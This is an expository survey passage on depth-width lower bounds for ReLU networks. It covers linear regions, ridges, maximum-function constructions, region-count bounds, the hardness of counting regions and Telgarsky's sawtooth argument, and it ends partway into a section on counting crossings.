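# Depth and Width Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks from Linear Regions, Ridges and Turán's Theorem

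## ReLU networks, linear regions and ridges

A neural network is a function built from units called neurons, which are arranged in layers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed nonlinear function. In a ReLU network that function is the rectified linear unit, $[t]_+ = \max(0, t)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. ReLU is among the most common choices in practice. It also lends itself to geometric study, because a ReLU network always computes a piecewise linear function. This is a continuous function whose graph consists of finitely many flat pieces that meet along creases.

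The number of layers and the number of neurons per layer limit how many pieces a network can produce and where it can put the creases between them. Depth-width lower bounds use these limits to rule out every network below a certain size for a particular function. Much of the work on exact computation concerns the maximum of $d$ numbers.

### The network, layer by layer

Take an input $x$ with $n$ real coordinates. The first hidden layer multiplies $x$ by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the biases) and applies ReLU to each coordinate. The second hidden layer does the same to the output of the first, and so on. After the last hidden layer comes one more weighted sum plus a constant, this time without ReLU. With two hidden layers the whole function is

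$$x \mapsto w \cdot \big[\,W_2\,[W_1 x + b_1]_+ + b_2\,\big]_+ + c .$$

If $W_1$ has $h_1$ rows and $W_2$ has $h_2$ rows, the two layers have widths $h_1$ and $h_2$. The width of the network is $\max(h_1, h_2)$, and its size is $h_1 + h_2$.

From here on, $L$ is the number of hidden layers, which is the number of times the network applies ReLU. Many papers, including Safran's *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks* (2026), also count the output layer. Their "depth $k$" means $L = k - 1$ hidden layers, so a "depth-3 network" has two.

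Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, work through a small example with two inputs, $x$ and $y$, and two hidden layers of three neurons each. The first layer computes $[x]_+$, $[y]_+$ and $[-y]_+$. Since $[y]_+ - [-y]_+ = y$, the second layer can recover $y$ itself, and its three neurons compute

$$v_1 = \big[\,y - [x]_+\big]_+, \qquad v_2 = [y]_+, \qquad v_3 = [-y]_+ .$$

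The output is $v_1 - v_2 + v_3$. Going through the cases gives four formulas, two of which coincide:

| Inputs | $v_1$ | $v_2$ | $v_3$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x \le 0$ and $y > 0$ | $y$ | $y$ | $0$ | $0$ |
| $x > 0$ and $y > x$ | $y - x$ | $y$ | $0$ | $-x$ |
| $x > 0$ and $0 < y \le x$ | $0$ | $y$ | $0$ | $-y$ |
| $y \le 0$ | $0$ | $0$ | $-y$ | $-y$ |

So the network computes $\max(-y, \min(0, -x))$, which is affine (linear plus a constant) on each part of the plane. Every ReLU network is piecewise affine in this way. At a given input, if a neuron is on, ReLU passes its argument through unchanged, and if it is off, ReLU outputs zero. As long as no neuron changes state, the network is a composition of affine maps and therefore affine. A network with $s$ neurons has at most $2^s$ on/off patterns, so there are finitely many pieces, each defined by linear inequalities.

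### Regions

A linear region of a network is a maximal connected part of the input space on which the network computes a single affine function. The example has three: one where the output is $0$, one where it is $-x$ and one where it is $-y$. Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions in common use that do not agree, and in this example their counts range from three to seven. The count of seven is the number of on/off patterns, two of which occur only along a half-line. A lower bound has to hold for every network that computes the function, so it makes sense to count regions of the function and ignore how a particular network produces them.

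The simplest case is a network with a single hidden layer. A first-layer neuron with weights $w$ and bias $b$ switches between off and on where $w \cdot x + b = 0$. This set is a hyperplane, which is a line for two inputs, a plane for three, and in general a flat set of dimension $n - 1$ that runs through the whole input space. A finite set of hyperplanes, together with the regions into which it cuts the space, is called a hyperplane arrangement. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) shows the arrangement of three first-layer neurons on two inputs. The three lines cut the plane into seven regions, the most that three lines can produce, and the eighth on/off pattern, with all three neurons off, never occurs.

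Deeper neurons can switch along surfaces that bend. Inside one region of the first layer's arrangement, the first layer acts as a single affine map, so the argument of a second-layer neuron is affine there and the neuron switches along a flat piece or does not switch at all. In the neighbouring region the first layer acts as a different affine map, and the switching surface continues at a different angle. The pieces join up because the network is continuous. In the example, the neuron $v_1 = [\,y - [x]_+]_+$ switches where $y = [x]_+$, which is the line $y = 0$ to the left of the vertical axis and the diagonal $y = x$ to the right. The neuron therefore switches along one bent line, which bends where the first-layer neuron $[x]_+$ switches. Such a surface is usually called a bent hyperplane. Near a typical point it looks like an ordinary hyperplane, but *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly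 Few Activation Patterns* (2019) points out that bent hyperplanes can together cut the space into many more regions than flat ones.

The neuron $v_2$ is a degenerate case because its argument, $[y]_+$, is zero on the entire half-plane $y \le 0$ rather than only on a curve. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, avoid this by leaving out any region on which the neuron's argument is constant. They note that this exclusion makes no difference for almost all choices of weights.

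### Ridges

The creases of a piecewise linear function are the points where it is not differentiable. They form flat pieces of dimension $n - 1$, and each such piece is a ridge. (Terminology varies here too: Grillo and Montúfar say "facet" for these pieces and keep "ridge" for faces one dimension lower.)

In the example, the ridges are three half-lines that start at the origin: the positive vertical axis, the diagonal in the upper right quadrant, and the negative horizontal axis. Neurons also switch in other places without producing ridges. Along the negative vertical axis, the neuron $[x]_+$ switches, but only $v_1$ depends on it and $v_1$ is off there. Along the positive horizontal axis, $-v_2$ and $v_3$ both have a crease, and the creases cancel. A ridge cannot occur without a switch, however, because the function is affine wherever no neuron changes state. Every ridge of the target function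 must therefore lie on the switching surfaces of the network's neurons, and the ridge-based lower bounds rely on this fact.

The maximum function $\mathrm{Max}_d(x_1, \dots, x_d) = \max\{x_1, \dots, x_d\}$ has $d$ linear regions, one for each coordinate that can be the largest, and it equals $x_i$ on the $i$-th region. It has $d(d-1)/2$ ridges, one for each pair $i, j$. The ridge for $i, j$ is the set where $x_i = x_j$ and no other coordinate is larger. The slope changes across this ridge because the largest coordinate switches between $x_i$ and $x_j$. For $d = 1000$ there are 1,000 regions but 499,500 ridges, so a method that counts regions starts from a much smaller number than one that tracks ridges.

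Each ridge of $\mathrm{Max}_d$ is only part of a hyperplane when $d$ is at least 3. The equation $x_1 = x_2$ defines a whole hyperplane, but where $x_3$ is larger than both, the tie does not affect the maximum. A first-layer neuron that switches exactly where $x_1 = x_2$ therefore also switches in places where $\mathrm{Max}_d$ has no ridge, and the rest of the network has to cancel the resulting change in slope.

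### The knockout tournament

For two numbers one hidden layer with three neurons is enough:

$$\max(a, b) = [a]_+ - [-a]_+ + [b - a]_+ .$$

The first two terms add up to $a$ whatever its sign, and the third adds $b-a$ when $b$ exceeds $a$. The network uses two neurons for $a$ because the output layer receives only the hidden layer's outputs, so $a$ has to pass through ReLU.

To find the maximum of more numbers, the network can compare them in pairs, then compare the winners in further rounds until one remains. *Towards Lower Bounds on the Depth of ReLU Neural Networks* (Hertrich, Basu and colleagues, 2021) describes this construction and credits it to Arora and colleagues. With four inputs, the first hidden layer has six neurons, and weighted sums of their outputs give $p = \max(x_1, x_2)$ and $q = \max(x_3, x_4)$. Second-layer neurons can form these sums themselves, so no extra layer is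 needed between rounds. The second hidden layer computes $[p]_+$, $[-p]_+$ and $[q - p]_+$, and the output layer combines them into $\max(p, q)$. On the input $(3, -1, 5, 2)$, the first round gives $p = 3$ and $q = 5$, the second layer produces $3$, $0$ and $2$, and the output is $5$.

Each further hidden layer doubles the number of inputs whose maximum the network can compute, so $\mathrm{Max}_d$ needs at most $\lceil \log_2 d \rceil$ hidden layers. If $d$ is not a power of two, some numbers are left unpaired along the way, and passing each one to the next layer takes two neurons. The first hidden layer is the widest, with three neurons for each pair, or about $3d/2$. For $d = 1000$ the network has ten hidden layers and width 1,500.

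This is a small network for a function with half a million ridges. Most of the lower bounds concern how wide the network must be if it has fewer layers.

### Why the maximum is the test case

There is a good reason to spend so much effort on one function. A hinge is the maximum of two affine functions, and sums of hinges represent only a small part of the piecewise linear functions in two or more dimensions. Wang and Sun (2005), in *Generalization of hinging hyperplanes*, showed that longer maxima repair this. In the form that Zimmermann (2026), in *Two Hidden Layers Suffice*, gives, the theorem reads as follows. For every piecewise linear function $f$ of $n$ variables there are finitely many affine maps $A_1, \dots, A_R$ from $\mathbb{R}^n$ to $\mathbb{R}^{n+1}$ and signs $\varepsilon_t = \pm 1$ such that

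$$f(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{R} \varepsilon_t\, \mathrm{Max}_{n+1}(A_t(x)) \quad \text{for every } x .$$

In words, $f$ is a signed sum of maxima of $n + 1$ affine functions each. The function from the example above has two variables, so maxima of three affine functions must suffice, and they do:

$$\max(-y, \min(0, -x)) = \max(-y, 0) + \max(-y, -x) - \max(-y, 0, -x) .$$

A maximum of two terms counts as a maximum of three with one term repeated. The number $n + 1$ cannot be lowered. Wang and Sun conjectured that some continuous piecewise linear functions on $\mathbb{R}^n$ are not linear combinations of maxima of $n$ affine functions, and Hertrich and colleagues proved it.

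The theorem makes $\mathrm{Max}_{n+1}$ the hardest function of its kind as far as depth goes. Suppose some network computes $\mathrm{Max}_{n+1}$ with $L$ hidden layers. Then every piecewise linear function of $n$ variables has a network with $L$ hidden layers too: put each affine map $A_t$ into the first-layer weights of its own copy, run the $R$ copies side by side, and let the output layer add them with the right signs. Together with the tournament this gives $\lceil \log_2(n+1) \rceil$ hidden layers for every piecewise linear function of $n$ variables. In the other direction, the identity

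$$\max\{x_1, \dots, x_{n+1}\} = x_{n+1} + \max\{0,\, x_1 - x_{n+1},\, \dots,\, x_n - x_{n+1}\}$$

turns a depth lower bound for $\mathrm{Max}_{n+1}$ into one for a function of $n$ variables, $\max\{0, x_1, \dots, x_n\}$.

A good width bound for the maximum does not guarantee a good one for other functions, because the number of copies $R$ depends on $f$ and can be very large. For a function with $p$ affine pieces, Hertrich and colleagues give a network with $\lceil \log_2(n+1) \rceil$ hidden layers and width $O(p^{2n^2+3n+1})$, which is polynomial in $p$ for fixed $n$ but impractically large for all but small $n$.

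### What a lower bound claims

An upper bound such as the tournament needs only one network, but a lower bound must show that no network of a given shape computes the function, whatever its real weights. Such a bound has the form "every network with $L$ hidden layers that computes $f$ has width at least $w$", and it leaves open what width is needed with $L + 1$ hidden layers. Three questions have this form, and their answers differ greatly.

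When width is unlimited, the question for exact computation is the smallest number of hidden layers $L$ with which some network equals $f$ at every input. Finding this number for the maximum was a prominent open problem until October 2026, when *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues, 2026) proved that two hidden layers can represent every piecewise linear function. A lower bound above two hidden layers can therefore hold only if it also restricts the width or the weights.

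In exact computation with limited width, we fix $L$ and ask how many neurons the largest layer must have. This is the depth-width trade-off in the strict sense. Safran's bounds for $\mathrm{Max}_d$ assume only that the network is correct on the cube $[0,1]^d$, which makes them stronger than the same bounds for networks that are correct on all of $\mathbb{R}^d$.

Approximation is a much more lenient standard than exact representation because it allows a small error, either at the worst input or on average over some distribution of inputs. A wide enough network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded domain to any desired accuracy, but such networks can compute only some of these functions exactly. If no network of a given shape comes close to $f$, then none equals $f$, but the converse fails. The functions $[t]_+$ and $[t - 0.001]_+$ differ by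 at most $0.001$ at every $t$, yet their creases are in different places. An argument based on the exact position of creases can therefore show that the second function does not equal the first, but not that it fails to approximate it.

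## How many linear regions a network can have

A network of a given shape cannot represent a function with more linear regions than the maximum that shape can produce over all choices of weights. There is an exact formula for this maximum when the network has one hidden layer. For deeper networks, there are upper and lower bounds that grow exponentially with the number of layers, although a network with random weights usually has far fewer regions than these bounds.

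### One hidden layer

For one hidden layer of $h$ neurons on $n$ inputs, the problem is to find the number of regions into which $h$ hyperplanes can cut $n$-dimensional space. It is at most

$$Z(h, n) = \sum_{j=0}^{n} \binom{h}{j},$$

where $\binom{h}{j}$ is the number of ways to choose $j$ of the $h$ hyperplanes. Papers on neural networks usually cite Zaslavsky's 1975 monograph for this formula, though Takai, Sannai and Cordonnier (2020), in *On the Number of Linear Functions Composing Deep Neural Network*, credit it to the nineteenth-century geometer Schläfli.

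The proof adds one hyperplane at a time. Suppose $h - 1$ hyperplanes are in place and a new one, $H$, comes in. The old hyperplanes meet $H$ in flat sets of dimension $n - 2$. These are hyperplanes inside $H$, which itself has dimension $n - 1$, so they cut $H$ into at most $Z(h-1, n-1)$ pieces. Each piece lies in one old region and splits it in two. The new total is therefore at most

$$Z(h-1, n) + Z(h-1, n-1) = Z(h, n),$$

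by Pascal's rule $\binom{h-1}{j} + \binom{h-1}{j-1} = \binom{h}{j}$. The induction starts from two easy cases: no hyperplanes leave one region, and $h$ points cut a line into $h + 1$ intervals. In the plane, two crossing lines make four regions. They cut a third line into three pieces, so it adds three regions, which accounts for the seven regions of three lines.

Equality holds when the hyperplanes are in general position, meaning that any $j \le n$ of them meet in a flat set of dimension $n - j$ and no $n + 1$ of them share a point. For lines in the plane, this means no two are parallel and no three go through one point. A small change to the weights and biases can put any arrangement in general position.

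Each region of the arrangement is a separate linear region of the network if the hyperplanes are distinct and no neuron has output weight zero. This is because the slope of the network changes by $a_i w_i$ across the hyperplane of a neuron with weights $w_i$ and output weight $a_i$, and no other neuron changes state there. So $Z(h, n)$ is the exact maximum for one hidden layer. For example, twelve neurons on two inputs give at most $1 + 12 + 66 = 79$ regions. When $h \le n$, the sum counts every subset of the neurons and equals $2^h$. When $h$ is much larger than $n$, it grows like $h^n/n!$, a polynomial in the width.

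### Cutting again and folding

The switching surfaces of second-layer neurons bend only at the first layer's hyperplanes, so inside each first-layer region they form an arrangement of at most $h_2$ hyperplanes. This arrangement cuts the region into at most $Z(h_2, n)$ pieces. A network with two hidden layers therefore has at most $Z(h_1, n) \cdot Z(h_2, n)$ linear regions. For two layers of six neurons on two inputs, this bound is $22 \times 22 = 484$.

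That product is hard to reach because the same second-layer neurons, with the same weights, have to cut every first-layer region well. A good strategy, called folding, is to have the first layer map many regions onto the same set, so that one well-designed second-layer pattern appears in all of them. The simplest fold is the absolute value, $|x| = [x]_+ + [-x]_+$, which takes two neurons. It sends $x$ and $-x$ to the same number, so whatever later layers compute from $|x|$ is mirrored about zero.

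Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, fold a stretch of the line into $p$ layers with $p$ neurons. Their function is

$$g(x) = [x]_+ - 2[x-1]_+ + 2[x-2]_+ - \dots \pm 2[x-(p-1)]_+ .$$

The function has slope $1$ on $(0,1)$, slope $-1$ on $(1,2)$, and so on up to $(p-1,p)$, and it maps each of these $p$ intervals onto $(0,1)$. With $p = 3$, the inputs $0.4$, $1.6$ and $2.4$ all map to $0.4$.

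For two inputs and two layers of six neurons, we can split the first layer into two groups of three, one supplying the terms of $g(x_1)$ and the other the terms of $g(x_2)$. The second-layer neurons sum these terms through their input weights, as in the tournament, so no extra layer is needed. The square $[0,3]^2$ consists of nine unit squares, and the map $(x_1, x_2) \mapsto (g(x_1), g(x_2))$ sends the interior of each onto the unit square $(0,1)^2$. We can choose the six second-layer neurons so that their lines are in general position and every two cross inside $(0,1)^2$, which they then cut into 22 pieces. All 22 pieces appear in each of the nine squares, so the network has at least $9 \times 22 = 198$ regions, whereas the same twelve neurons in one layer give at most 79.

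Two neighbouring copies would merge into one region if the function had the same slope on both sides of the fold. The mirror reverses the slope perpendicular to the fold, so the copies stay separate wherever that slope is not zero. Generic output weights make it nonzero in every piece where at least one second-layer neuron is on. Some choice of signs for the neurons' arguments also ensures that no piece has all six neurons off, because reversing a sign leaves the neuron's line in place and only 22 of the 64 on/off patterns occur.

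With more layers, the network repeats the fold. The second layer stretches the unit cube by a factor $p$ and folds it again, and so on up to the last hidden layer, which draws an arrangement in general position. Each folding layer of width $h_l$ has $\lfloor h_l/n \rfloor$ neurons for each input coordinate and multiplies the number of copies by $\lfloor h_l/n \rfloor^n$. Hence some network with $L$ hidden layers, each of width at least $n$, has at least

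$$\left(\prod_{l=1}^{L-1} \left\lfloor \frac{h_l}{n} \right\rfloor^{n}\right) \sum_{j=0}^{n} \binom{h_L}{j}$$

regions. For a fixed number of inputs this is exponential in $L$ and polynomial in the width.

Comparing networks with the same number of neurons slightly favors the deeper one, which has more connections. With two inputs, two layers of six neurons have 67 parameters (weights and biases), while one layer of twelve has 49. But a single layer with at most 67 parameters can have only sixteen neurons, which give at most 137 regions.

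### Upper bounds and the dimension of the image

Counting on/off patterns gives an upper bound of $2^s$ regions, which is 4,096 in the example. Multiplying the number of cuts layer by layer gives a much tighter bound. If the number of inputs $n$ is fixed and all $L$ hidden layers have width $h$, this product is of order $h^{Ln}$, the bound that Raghu and colleagues published in 2017. The lower bound from folding has the same order in $h$, so the two bounds differ only by a factor that depends on $n$ and $L$.

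Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2018), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, tightened the product by tracking the dimension of each region's image, the set of output vectors a layer produces for inputs in that region. If only $k$ of the layer's neurons are on in the region, all other coordinates are zero and the image has dimension at most $k$. The next layer can therefore cut the region into at most $Z(h, k)$ pieces, however many inputs the network has. Later layers are affine on each piece, so they cannot raise the dimension of its image above $k$.

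A network with two inputs and two layers of two neurons shows the effect. The first layer makes four regions. Where both neurons are on, the image is two-dimensional and the second layer can cut it into four. In each of the two regions with one neuron on, the image lies on a line, which two neurons cut into at most three pieces. Where both are off, the image is a single point and no later layer can cut the region. The total is at most $4 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 11$, whereas the product of the layers' maximum counts is $4 \cdot 4 = 16$. With a third layer of two neurons, the same reasoning gives at most 30, against 64 for the product. Serra and colleagues draw a network of this shape that has 20 regions.

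For $L$ hidden layers the bound is

$$\sum_{(j_1, \dots, j_L)} \prod_{l=1}^{L} \binom{h_l}{j_l}, \qquad 0 \le j_l \le \min\{n,\; h_1 - j_1,\; \dots,\; h_{l-1} - j_{l-1},\; h_l\} .$$

For each layer $l$ before the last, $j_l$ is the number of neurons that are off, so $h_l - j_l$ are on and limit the dimension in all later layers. At most $\binom{h_l}{j}$ patterns have exactly $j$ neurons off. The bound assigns the allowed number of regions to the patterns with the fewest neurons off, because these allow later layers to cut the regions into the most pieces. The proof therefore doesn't require knowing how many neurons are off in each region of a real network.

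The table applies these formulas to twelve neurons and two inputs. The figure of 352 comes from a better fold by Serra and colleagues, which replaces $\lfloor h_l/n \rfloor$ with $\lfloor h_l/n \rfloor + 1$ in the lower bound when every layer has at least $3n$ neurons.

| Hidden layers | Maximum is at least | Maximum is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 79 | 79 |
| 6, 6 | 352 | 484 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 176 | 1,331 |

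For three layers of four units, the gap between the bounds is so wide that the formulas don't determine whether this network can have more regions than one with two layers of six. The review of earlier work in *Tight Asymptotic Bounds on the Maximum Number of Linear Regions* (November 2026) still lists the 2018 results as the tighter bounds for deep ReLU networks and mentions an exact count only for networks with one input.

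That exact count is easy to state. On an interval where the earlier layers are affine, each neuron of layer $l$ switches at most once, so the layer cuts the interval into at most $h_l + 1$ parts. The number of regions is therefore at most

$$\prod_{l=1}^{L} (h_l + 1),$$

and Serra and colleagues proved that some network attains it if every layer has at least three neurons. The fold $g$ above falls a little short. It is constant on the half-line $x \le 0$, where all its neurons are off, and later layers can do nothing with a constant. The improved fold turns some neurons around so that none of its $h_l + 1$ pieces is constant. Two layers of six on one input can thus have 49 regions, and one layer of twelve can have 13.

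### When depth lowers the maximum

Depth does not always raise the maximum number of regions. If there are at least as many inputs as neurons, one hidden layer of $s$ neurons can produce all $2^s$ activation patterns. A network with the same neurons split across several layers cannot, because wherever the first layer is entirely off, the later layers receive a constant input and only one of their patterns occurs. With four inputs and four neurons, one layer can have 16 regions, while two layers of two can have at most 11. Serra and colleagues proved that for $L$ layers of equal width, the maximum for the deep network divided by the maximum for the shallow one tends to zero as $L$ grows, provided there are always at least as many inputs as neurons. The advantage of depth in region counts therefore appears in networks with many more neurons than inputs.

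The order of the layers also matters. For two hidden layers and at least as many inputs as either layer has neurons, the upper bound simplifies to $\sum_{j=0}^{h_1} \binom{h_1 + h_2}{j}$. This gives at most 57 regions for widths 4 and 2, but at most 22 for widths 2 and 4. A narrow first layer lowers the bound because later layers cannot restore the dimensions it removes.

To see whether real networks behave this way, Serra and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels per image. Each network had 22 neurons in two hidden layers, and they trained ten networks for every possible split of neurons between the layers. They counted the regions inside the cube of valid images with an integer program that has one on/off variable per neuron. The counts varied with the split in the same lopsided way as the bound. Among networks with at least four neurons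 in each layer, the region count was also related to accuracy, but networks with a very narrow layer could have many regions and still perform poorly.

The maximum number of regions is also a poor guide to which functions a network can compute. Takai and colleagues compared ordinary networks with one hidden layer to symmetric ones, whose output stays the same when the inputs are reordered. Symmetric networks cannot even approximate a function that depends on the order of its inputs, but with $n$ inputs and $mn$ neurons, the maximum grows like $m^n$ for both kinds. The symmetric networks reach this count because most of their regions are copies of one another with the inputs reordered. Takai and colleagues therefore proposed counting regions related by such a symmetry as one.

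### The typical number of regions

The folding network has carefully chosen weights. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* that when weights and biases are random, as they are before training, the average number of regions along a line segment in the input space grows only linearly with the total number of neurons, whatever the depth.

The reason is clearest for one input. Write a neuron's output as $[z(x) - b]_+$, where $b$ is its bias and $z$ depends on the earlier layers. The neuron switches where the graph of $z$ crosses the height $b$. Suppose that the density of $b$, once the other parameters are fixed, is never above $C_{\text{bias}}$, and that the average of $|z'(x)|$ is at most $C_{\text{grad}}$ at every $x$. On an interval $I$, the number of crossings summed over all heights equals the total distance that the graph climbs and descends,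 $\int_I |z'(x)|\,dx$. So the expected number of switches is at most

$$C_{\text{bias}} \int_I \mathbb{E}\,|z'(x)|\,dx \;\le\; C_{\text{bias}}\, C_{\text{grad}}\, |I| .$$

Each neuron thus adds a bounded number of breakpoints per unit length, and these contributions add up over the neurons instead of multiplying from layer to layer. A folding network can multiply its breakpoints with each layer because each further fold also multiplies the slopes by $p$, so no constant $C_{\text{grad}}$ holds for all depths.

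For $n$ inputs, the same two researchers proved the corresponding theorem in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*. It needs several assumptions. No two connections share a weight. The weights have a joint probability density, and so do the biases once the weights are fixed. For every neuron, every input and every $m \ge 1$, the average of $\|\nabla z\|^m$ is at most $C_{\text{grad}}^m$. Finally, the density of any $k$ biases, given all other parameters, is at most $C_{\text{bias}}^k$. Then, in any cube above a certain size, the expected number of on/off regions of a network with $s \ge n$ neurons is at most

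$$\text{volume of the cube} \times \frac{(T s)^n}{n!},$$

where $T$ depends only on the two constants. The number of linear regions is never larger than this count.

The formula doesn't include depth, but depth can affect $T$. For the usual random initialization, the bound on $C_{\text{grad}}$ depends on the sum of the reciprocals of the layer widths. If all layers have the same width, this sum is the ratio of depth to width, which is small in wide networks but not in narrow and very deep ones.

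The paper also predicts that the average total over the whole space is about $s^n/n!$, the leading term of Zaslavsky's formula for a single layer of $s$ neurons, and its measurements agree. A network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons on two inputs started out with about $96^2/2 = 4{,}608$ regions, while the best weights for that shape give at least 44 million by the improved folding bound. Such networks were then trained to memorize random points with random labels, a task for which more regions should help. The number of regions rose somewhat with the amount of memorization but stayed within a small constant factor of its starting value, and training failed on the hardest version of the task. Different learning rates and different scales of the initial weights gave similar results.

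On MNIST, Hanin and Rolnick counted regions along lines through the origin and a random training image. The count was very close to the number of neurons at the start of training, fell slightly early on, and then recovered. The networks were small and reached 95 to 98 percent accuracy. These counts come from one- and two-dimensional slices of a 784-dimensional space. The theorem does not guarantee that gradients and biases stay well behaved during training, so the evidence for trained networks is empirical.

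Montúfar and colleagues pointed out that a network with many regions keeps them if its parameters change by a small enough amount, so such networks have positive probability under any reasonable distribution over the parameters. But that amount can be tiny. When Hanin and Rolnick added random noise of standard deviation 0.1 to the parameters of a deep network that computes a sawtooth, the number of pieces fell drastically.

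Kogan, Jananthan and Kepner (2025), in *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs*, obtained the leading constant for one input over the whole real line. With Gaussian weights under the standard scaling and Gaussian biases, the expected number of breakpoints divided by the total number of neurons tends to 1 as all layer widths go to infinity. A first-layer neuron switches exactly once. In the limit, the argument of a deeper neuron is a random Gaussian function, which they computed crosses zero once on average, at any depth. Almost every breakpoint survives to the output because a wide layer nearly always has an active neuron to transmit it. For three layers of 100 neurons, this suggests roughly 300 regions, while the exact maximum is $101^3$, just over a million.

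The average number of linear regions does not give depth-width lower bounds, because those bounds must also hold for the rare weights that make a network fold its input space. But the average does show that the maximum number of regions is a poor indication of what a network of a given shape usually computes.

### Counting the regions of a given network

Zaslavsky's formula gives the number of regions when the hyperplanes are in general position. A particular network's hyperplanes may be in special position, and Stargalla and colleagues proved that counting its regions is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, under all six definitions of a region. An efficient algorithm for counting regions could therefore be used to efficiently count the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check, such as the satisfying assignments of a logical formula.

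The proof starts from Linial's result that counting the regions of a hyperplane arrangement is #P-hard. Given hyperplanes $w_i \cdot x = 0$, we can choose the signs of the $w_i$ so that they all point towards one common region. The network $\sum_i [w_i \cdot x]_+$ then has exactly one linear region for each region of the arrangement. The problem stays hard when every neuron compares two inputs, $[x_i - x_j]_+$. Such a network defines a graph with a vertex for each input and an edge for each neuron, and its linear regions correspond to the ways of directing the edges without creating a directed cycle. With three inputs and all three comparisons, there are $2^3 = 8$ ways to direct the edges. Two of them form directed cycles, which would require $x_1 > x_2 > x_3 > x_1$ or the reverse, so six regions remain, one for each order of the inputs.

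Deciding whether a network with one hidden layer has more than one linear region is much easier. Such a network has a single region exactly when the changes of slope cancel within every group of neurons that share a hyperplane, as they do in $[x]_+ - [-x]_+$.

With two hidden layers, even this yes-or-no question is NP-complete for the four definitions that depend only on the function. From a logical formula with $n$ variables, Stargalla and colleagues build a network whose second hidden layer has a single neuron. The network is zero everywhere if no assignment satisfies the formula. Each satisfying assignment, read as a vector of zeros and ones, produces a bump of height $1/(n+1)$ at that vector. Two networks compute the same function when their difference is zero everywhere, so the same construction makes it coNP-complete to decide whether two networks with $L$ hidden layers agree, for every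 fixed $L \ge 2$. With one hidden layer there is a polynomial-time test.

Approximating the number of regions is also hard. With three or more hidden layers and $n$ inputs, it is NP-hard to compute an estimate guaranteed to be at most the true count and more than $1/(2^n + 1)$ of it. A slightly weaker result holds for two hidden layers. It is open whether an efficient algorithm can estimate the count for one hidden layer. For three of the six definitions, an algorithm can count the regions with polynomial memory, though it may take exponential time. For the definition based on the smallest division into convex pieces, Stargalla and colleagues leave open whether any finite algorithm exists.

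## Lower bounds from counting regions, and the functions they cannot handle

The maximum number of regions gives a strong lower bound on width only for a function with very many regions that a small deeper network can still compute. Matus Telgarsky found such a function with only one input in 2015. His argument also covers approximation, and a small change to it gives bounds for smooth functions such as $x^2$, but it gives only very weak bounds for $\mathrm{Max}_d$.

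### Pieces along a line

Restricting a ReLU network to a line through the input space gives a network with one input. If the points of the line are $x = a + tv$ for real $t$, a first-layer neuron with weights $u$ and bias $b$ has the argument $u \cdot x + b = (u \cdot v)\,t + (u \cdot a + b)$, which is affine in $t$, and all later layers stay the same. So the exact count for one input applies along every line, and a network with $L$ hidden layers of width at most $w$ has at most $(w+1)^L$ pieces on each line.

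Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, used a slightly weaker bound, $(2w)^L$, which follows from two rules for piecewise linear functions of one variable. If $f$ has $p$ pieces and $g$ has $q$, then $f + g$ has at most $p + q$, because its breakpoints are breakpoints of $f$ or $g$. The composition $f(g(t))$ has at most $pq$, because $g$ is linear on each of its pieces and so crosses each breakpoint of $f$ at most once there. ReLU has two pieces, so each neuron at most doubles the number of pieces of its argument, and a weighted sum of $w$ neurons has at most $w$ times as many pieces as one neuron. Each layer therefore multiplies the number of pieces by at most $2w$, which gives $(2w)^L$ after $L$ layers. *Optimal approximation of piecewise smooth functions using deep ReLU neural networks* (2017) applies the same induction to a network with many inputs,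 restricted to a line.

In both bounds the width is in the base and the number of layers is in the exponent. If $f$ has $N$ pieces on some line, a network with $L$ hidden layers that computes $f$ has width

$$w \ge N^{1/L} - 1 .$$

### The sawtooth

Telgarsky's function starts from a single tent on the interval $[0,1]$:

$$T(x) = \begin{cases} 2x & 0 \le x \le 1/2 \\ 2 - 2x & 1/2 < x \le 1 \end{cases} \qquad = \; 2[x]_+ - 4[x - \tfrac12]_+ .$$

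This is the two-piece fold of Montúfar and colleagues with the input scaled by 2. One hidden layer of two neurons computes $T$, and $T$ maps $[0,1]$ onto itself, so we can feed its output back in. Let $T^k$ be $T$ applied $k$ times. The second hidden layer forms $T(x)$ as a weighted sum of the first layer's outputs and applies $T$ to it, the third does the same with $T^2(x)$, and so on. A network with $k$ hidden layers of width 2 therefore computes $T^k$.

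Because $T$ folds the interval in two, the graph of $T^{k+1}(x) = T^k(T(x))$ is a half-width copy of the graph of $T^k$ followed by its mirror image, so each application doubles the number of pieces. So $T^k$ is a sawtooth with $2^{k-1}$ teeth and $2^k$ pieces, whose slopes alternate between $2^k$ and $-2^k$. At the points $i/2^k$ it equals 0 when $i$ is even and 1 when $i$ is odd. For example, $T$ maps $0.3$ to $0.6$, $0.6$ to $0.8$, and $0.8$ to $0.4$, so $T^3(0.3) = 0.4$.

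All $k$ layers use the same weights. Telgarsky points out that a recurrent network, which applies one small network repeatedly, can therefore compute $T^k$ with a number of parameters that does not depend on $k$.

A network with $L$ hidden layers that computes $T^k$ exactly has, by the formula above, width at least $2^{k/L} - 1$. For fixed $L$, this bound grows exponentially in $k$, while the deep network grows only in depth.

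### Counting crossings

That bound rules out only small shallow networks that equal $T^k$ exactly. Telgarsky showed that such networks cannot come close to $T^k$ either, by counting how often a function crosses the height $1/2$.

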